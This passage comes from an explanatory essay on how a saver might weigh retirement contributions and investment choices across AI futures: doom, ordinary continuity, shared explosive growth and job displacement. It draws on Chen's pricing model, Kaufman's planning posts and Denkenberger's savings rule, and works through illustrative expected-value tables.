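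The households are identical, so they all save more and end up with the same shares as before. Each would be better off if they could agree to stop the extra saving.

The 35-year-old isn't in that trap yet, because most of her neighbours aren't saving in order to own AI labour. Under Maresca's rule, her extra savings would get her a larger share. But that rule is an assumption, and Maresca leaves open whether markets or politics would divide up the AI labour. Maresca also fixes the total amount, so nobody can respond to a shortage by building more. If governments instead gave every household an AI worker to replace its lost wages, richer households would receive no extra labour. In practice, the closest she can come to buying a claim on AI labour is to own shares in the companies that control it.

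### The price of protection

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) asks how much investors should pay for shares that do well when AI makes those investors poorer. In the model, there is a small chance each year that AI suddenly raises total output by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it. That investor's household then has 25% less to spend (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). The rest of the output goes to founders and other owners of private AI companies, which ordinary investors can't buy into.

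AI agents wrote most of the paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, gave them an outline and a set of tests, chose the best of several drafts and corrected some errors by hand. In his preface, he warns that Proposition 3, about when households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as written. The results below come from the paper's basic pricing model and its Proposition 2, about extinction, and don't rely on Proposition 3.

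The formula for a saved dollar shows why AI stocks are attractive in this model. With Chen's figure of γ = 4, a 25% fall in spending makes an extra dollar worth about 3.2 times as much. In a break, dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level for AI stocks and 1.2 times for other stocks. Counting only dividends, a dollar invested in AI stocks is therefore worth about 10 times as much as before, and a dollar in other stocks about 3.8 times.

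Investors who understand this will bid up the price of AI stocks. A stock's *price-dividend ratio* is its price divided by the dividends it pays in a year. If there is a 1% chance of a break each year and no risk of extinction, the ratio is 26.5 for AI stocks and 13.3 for others, so investors pay about twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, they pay 1.1 times as much.

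Proposition 2 states that the gap narrows when more of the breaks end in extinction. If 20% of them do, investors pay only 1.7 times as much. The gap narrows because displacement becomes less likely, so the result is consistent with ignoring doom when choosing which fund to own. Chen keeps the total chance of a break at 1% a year, so each extinction replaces a break that people would have survived, and the chance of surviving one falls to 0.8% a year. Investors also pay 1.7 times as much in a version with a 0.8% chance of a break and no extinction. The saver's choice between the steady fund and the growth fund likewise depended on how likely each surviving world was.

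For the 35-year-old, the high price of AI stocks matters as much as the protection they offer. At 26.5 times dividends, $1,000 of AI stocks pays her about $38 a year, while $1,000 of other stocks pays about $75, so she would give up about half the dividend income on that money in every year without a break. If she expects a break to hurt her about as much as it hurts the typical investor, the price already reflects that, and she has no reason to own more AI stocks than other people do. The extra protection is worth paying for if a break would hurt her more, for example because nearly all her income comes from a job that AI could soon do.

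## Adding up the surviving worlds: ordinary continuity against explosive growth

Savings are very valuable to the 35-year-old if she loses her job in a boom, but almost useless if the boom makes everyone rich. She has to weigh both possibilities against the chance that life carries on much as before. If she leaves doom out of the calculation, she needs the probability of each outcome given that the world survives, which can be very different from the probability she started with.

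### Where the doom comes from

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. Transformative AI arrives in 60 of them and causes doom in 30. Of the 70 futures that survive, 30 have transformative AI. Its chance of arriving was 60%, but it appears in only 43% of surviving worlds. If t is the chance that it arrives and d is the chance that it is fatal when it does, its share of surviving worlds is

t(1 − d)/(1 − t·d)

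The share is lower than t because AI doom happens only in worlds where AI is powerful. Growiec and Prettner describe extinction after transformative AI arrives as the main contributor to p(doom). Surviving worlds are therefore more ordinary, on average, than the full set of futures.

How much more ordinary depends on why she is afraid.

| Chance of transformative AI | Chance that it is fatal | Total chance of doom | Its share of surviving worlds |
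|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 43% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 82% |
| 60% | 75% | 45% | 27% |

A saver can't tell from her p(doom) alone whether to plan mostly for ordinary or transformed worlds. If it rises from 30% to 45% because AI is advancing faster than she expected, she should now plan mostly for transformed worlds. If it rises by the same amount because AI looks harder to control, she should plan mostly for ordinary ones.

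The fastest booms may also be the most dangerous. Chen, following Jones, places the highest extinction risk where AI is powerful enough to produce enormous growth. Suppose that of the 60 futures with transformative AI, 30 have slower change that is fatal a fifth of the time, and 30 have explosive growth that is fatal four-fifths of the time. Doom still occurs in 30 futures. But explosive growth, which started with a 30% chance, occurs in only about 9% of the surviving worlds.

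### Kaufman's three futures

Jeff Kaufman plans around a similar division. In *Personal AI Planning*, he argues that most futures with extremely capable AI look either very good or very bad, and that how he saves and spends won't matter much "if we all become rich, or dead". He expects his choices to matter most if AI is only about as transformative as the internet. So in November 2024 he was planning his personal life mainly for that world, although he thought serious changes could come within two to five years. He used historical returns and utility prices to decide on solar panels, and booked dance gigs a year or more ahead.

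He can use the argument to decide which world to plan for, but not how much to give up for it. If savings help only in the ordinary world, he has less reason to cut his spending today as that world becomes less likely.

Kaufman has since reached that conclusion. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), he writes that the chances of a basically normal world are "getting pretty small". His household gave away 81% of its 2025 income and drew $72,000 from ordinary savings to do so. It still put about $51,000 into retirement accounts that year, but he now thinks the household should stop those contributions so that it can donate more.

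His finances make this less risky than it sounds. If the household paid off the house from savings, it would have about $1 million left. He estimates an income, including rent from tenants, of around $100,000 a year before tax, roughly what the family now spends apart from taxes and donations. Much of that income depends on the tenants still being able to pay.

Kaufman also gives odds for 2028 but warns readers not to take them too seriously. He puts about 10% on disaster, 10% on a very good future and 35% on "weird futures" in which people are alive but things aren't clearly good. That leaves 45% for a world that hasn't changed substantially. The weird futures don't fit his division into rich, dead and normal. He recognises that a bad future short of extinction is probably his largest financial risk, but he doubts that moderately higher savings would help him much in it. They might help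 a household with less money.

### Could a few worlds reward wealth enormously?

A commenter on *Personal AI Planning* replied that money could matter far more after AI transforms the world, if a person has it at a crucial moment. Someone might need to be alive and able to afford a treatment that greatly extends life when it arrives. People might also compete for resources, perhaps even bidding for whole solar systems at auction. The commenter didn't act on this reasoning, partly because they expected AI progress to stall first, but wondered whether even a small chance of such outcomes was worth planning for.

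Another commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* imagined $1,000 growing to $1 million by 2040. If the saver's $50,000 also grew a thousandfold, she would have $50 million, and drawing 4% a year would let her spend 37 times as much as she does now. Her first dollars in the market would matter greatly in such a world, but an extra dollar saved today would matter much less because she would already be rich. The value of that extra dollar, calculated as return times spending to the power −γ, would be 27 with γ = 1 but only 0.7 with γ = 2.

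The life-extending treatment is a better argument for saving, because a person either can afford it or can't. Suppose its price is equally likely to be anything up to $1 million. An extra $1,000 raises her chance of affording it by 0.1 percentage points. If she values her life at $10 million, this is worth $10,000 to her, ten times what she saved. Even a 5% chance of that world would add 50 cents to the expected value of each dollar saved.

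But the provider might base its price on wealth. A commenter on *Rational retirement plans*, a post arguing that money saved for more than 20 years will return almost nothing, imagined a company that charges patients a percentage of their net assets and ranks its waiting list by severity of illness and wealth. Extra savings would then raise a patient's bill as well as move them up the list.

The prospect of buying a share of the galaxy is an even weaker reason to save. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* argues that this would require a very particular distribution of power. Society would have to be unequal enough to shut billions of people out permanently, yet the richest owners would have to leave small shareholders alone. The piece also expresses doubt that having $107,500 invested instead of $100,000 would make any measurable difference.

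### Four worlds and one dollar

To compare these worlds, we set her present spending at 1 and γ at 2, so a dollar spent today is worth 1. The inputs below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| World | Probability | What a saved dollar becomes | Her spending then | Value of the saved dollar there | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | 20% | Buys nothing | None | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary continuity | 40% | $2 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
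| Shared explosive growth | 25% | $5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Displacement | 15% | $5 | 0.5 | 20 | 3.00 |

The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes one view that matches ordinary continuity, in which AI is just the latest technology to keep living standards rising at their usual rate. In that world, savings would double in about 18 years at 4% a year after inflation. Her shares grow fivefold in both booms, which differ only in whether the growth reaches her household.

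Altogether, one more saved dollar is worth about 3.8, so she should save more than she does. The advantage of each further dollar shrinks as she saves more, because she gives up more valuable spending today and becomes less poor in the displacement world.

Displacement supplies 79% of the value of saving, although it is the least likely of the surviving worlds. Ordinary continuity supplies 21%. Shared growth supplies less than 1%, so Kaufman is right that savings do little if everyone becomes rich. If displacement's 15% probability went to ordinary continuity instead, ordinary continuity would supply 99% of the value, and his argument would be almost exactly right. But a 4% chance of displacement adds as much to the value of saving as a 40% chance of ordinary continuity.

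Given Kaufman's odds for 2028, if only about one in eight of his weird futures resembled this kind of displacement, the weird futures would matter as much as all the normal ones to someone whose spending would halve. A household like his, which could live on what it already owns, has much less to gain from another saved dollar.

Growth and job losses may well occur together, as they do in Maresca's model. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes scenarios by Anthropic's economists in which the strongest growth comes with the greatest disruption to white-collar work. In their mildest scenario, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and adds 1.6% to GDP. Anton Korinek, one of the economists, expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading.

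Other experts expect less dramatic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and about 400 ordinary Americans between October 2025 and February 2026. Even if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expected the economy to grow only around 4% a year and AI to eliminate about 10 million American jobs by 2050.

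A saver who shares that view might put 70% on ordinary continuity and 5% on each boom, leaving doom at 20%. A saved dollar is then worth 2.4, and displacement still accounts for 42% of that value.

### How much doom would make saving pointless?

In the original example, the average value of a saved dollar across surviving worlds is 3.8/0.8, or about 4.8. If the chance of doom is p, a saved dollar is worth (1 − p) × 4.8, compared with 1 for a dollar spent today. Saving one more dollar is therefore better than spending it as long as p is below about 79%.

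If displacement's 15% moves to ordinary continuity, the break-even chance of doom falls to about 28%. Two people could therefore both put doom at 50% and agree about the chance of shared growth, yet the one who sees a risk of displacement should save more, while the one who expects ordinary continuity in its place should save less.

Displacement matters so much because share prices boom while she loses income. If her shares grew fivefold but her spending stayed at its present level, the break-even would be 49%. With γ = 2, halving her spending as well makes each dollar four times as valuable to her, which raises the break-even to 79%.

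| Risk aversion (γ) | Value of a saved dollar | Share from displacement | Break-even chance of doom | Break-even with no displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 47% | 65% | 46% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 62% | 67% | 35% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 79% | 79% | 28% |
| 4 | 12.8 | 94% | 94% | 27% |

A more cautious person should keep saving at a higher risk of doom if displacement is possible, because she minds poverty more. Without displacement, caution slightly lowers the doom risk at which saving stops being worthwhile, because extra money in a rich world matters even less to her.

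These break-evens are much higher than the 12% or 23% at which the 35-year-old should have stopped contributing. In that example, her savings only kept up with inflation, and she was already saving the right amount for a safe and ordinary future. In the present example, if a saved dollar only keeps its value under ordinary continuity and displacement is impossible, the next dollar isn't worth saving even with no risk of doom. With displacement back at 15%, the break-even is still 77%. The result therefore depends on an ordinary investment return mainly when displacement is impossible.

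It depends much more on politics. Chen's paper includes a boom in which output grows tenfold while a typical household's spending halves, much like the displacement world here. A 30% tax on the AI owners, passed on to the household, would raise its spending to three and a half times the starting level, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted. If that happened in the displacement world and her shares still grew fivefold, the break-even chance of doom would drop from 79% to about 8%.

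She can't count on such a tax, especially if she lives in a country with no major AI companies. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* thinks those countries could afford only a much lower basic income. The article says most readers probably don't have time to save enough to live on permanently, but the commenter points out that even a smaller sum would support them for longer.

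The 79% break-even also assumes that extra doom risk reduces the chance of every surviving world in the same proportion. If the saver becomes more afraid only because AI looks harder to control, ordinary continuity stays at 40%, the added risk reduces only the chances of the two booms, and the break-even falls to about 57%. If she becomes more afraid because transformative AI looks more likely, and the chance that it is fatal stays at one third, saving becomes *more* valuable. If such AI were certain, doom would rise from 20% to 33%, but a saved dollar would be worth 5.0 instead of 3.8 because displacement would also be more likely.

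### Saving in proportion to an ordinary future

*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, by Denkenberger, gives a simpler rule, which is to multiply normal saving by the chance that transformative AI won't arrive before retirement. That chance is 40% in the four-world example, so the saver would cut her yearly contribution from $6,000 to $2,400.

The rule assumes that savings are useless in every world with transformative AI and that contributions should fall as fast as the value of a saved dollar.

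Suppose the first assumption is true. A saved dollar is worth 2 if the future is certain to be ordinary and 0.8 if only 40% of futures are ordinary, so its value falls to 40% of normal, as the rule implies. But the right contribution may fall by less. Suppose someone earns $60,000, would normally save $6,000, and will live only on her savings in retirement. With γ = 1, she should save about $2,550, close to the rule's $2,400. With γ = 2 she should save about $3,900, and with γ = 4 about $4,900, because a higher γ makes a retirement on very little worse for her.

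Denkenberger says that initial calculations also suggested saving somewhat more than the rule implies, to keep the same confidence of not running out. For someone with other pensions, the rule can instead lead to saving too much. When the 35-year-old applied it to doom alone, the resulting savings rate was too high unless her γ was about 8 or higher.

The first assumption causes a bigger problem. In the four-world example, a saved dollar is worth 3.8, nearly twice its value in a future that is certain to be ordinary. She should therefore save more than normal, but under the rule she would save 60% less. If ordinary continuity has a 40% chance, any chance of displacement above about 6% makes a saved dollar worth more than in normal times.

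Denkenberger's exception for people who expect to lose their jobs to AI soon doesn't solve this, because someone with a 6% chance of losing their job doesn't expect to lose it. Many office workers should probably put their risk at least that high, so an exception that included them would cover much of the rule's audience.

Denkenberger also points out that most readers are young and can change their plans as they learn more. That is a good reason not to agonise over the exact percentage, but saving too little is harder to correct than saving too much. She can stop saving if the world becomes rich, but if she has saved too little when she loses her job for good, she will have no wages to save from.

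Employer contributions are another exception. Many American employers add money to a worker's account when she contributes. If her employer matches her contributions dollar for dollar, each dollar she saves pays twice as much, and the break-even chance of doom rises from 28% to 64% even with no displacement.

### What to own, and how soon she can reach it

The same calculation can compare investments. Each world's weight is its probability multiplied by the value of a dollar to her in that world, which gives 0.40 for ordinary continuity, 0.60 for displacement and almost nothing for shared growth. A dollar that an investment pays if she loses her job therefore counts one and a half times as much as a dollar it pays under ordinary continuity.

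An index fund that turns a dollar into $2 under ordinary continuity and $5 in the booms is worth 3.8. An investment that pays $2 in every surviving world is worth 2.0. A specialised AI fund that just keeps up with inflation in an ordinary future would have to pay about $5.70 in the booms to match the index fund. It might, but she has no reliable way to know, and its price may already reflect the protection it offers.

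Betting on one company is much worse than holding a broad fund, even if the average return is the same. Suppose the displaced saver has a $15,000 state benefit and draws 4% a year from what her $50,000 has become. If her fund grew fivefold, she can spend $25,000 a year. If she bought a single company with a 20% chance of growing 25-fold and an 80% chance of failing, she will have either $65,000 a year or $15,000. With γ = 2, that gamble is only as good as a guaranteed $17,700 a year. With a broad fund, she doesn't have to guess as much about which company will win, and the fund also suits the ordinary world. Kaufman suspects that markets are underreacting to AI, but he hadn't acted on this because he found it hard to identify winners and losers that prices didn't already reflect.

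A commenter on *Rational retirement plans* suggested that someone who expects the world to change around 2043 could buy a fund designed for people retiring in 2040. Such funds usually move from shares into bonds as the retirement date approaches. This makes their value steadier if she wants to spend the money around 2040, but she would own fewer shares if a boom put her out of work in the late 2030s.

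She also needs to be able to reach the money, because she could be displaced at 45, long before an ordinary retirement. Kaufman advises against tying money up even at a good return, and he has wondered whether his household's $30,000 solar panels were a mistake. They lower its bills in most surviving worlds, but he can't easily turn them back into cash.

Zvi Mowshowitz prefers to talk about building up assets over time rather than saving for retirement, because the case for building assets doesn't depend on a normal future. He writes that in some transformed worlds no preparation is necessary, while in others starting with capital is very important.

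Retirement accounts can serve this purpose because savers can sometimes withdraw money before they retire. Kaufman's *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) explains several ways to take money out of an American Roth 401(k), a workplace account funded from taxed income. A worker can often move the money to a Roth IRA, where she can freely withdraw her contributions. After five years she may also be able to take out gains before the usual age of 59½, for example through a fixed series of regular payments. Some of these options require the employer's permission or are available only after she leaves the job, so she should check the terms before relying on them.

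Kaufman adds that means tests, which limit help to people with little money, generally ignore retirement accounts but count ordinary investments. If that is still true when a saver loses her job to AI, keeping $50,000 in a retirement account rather than a brokerage account might let her qualify for help. Money she expects to need soon still belongs outside a retirement account, where she can spend it freely.
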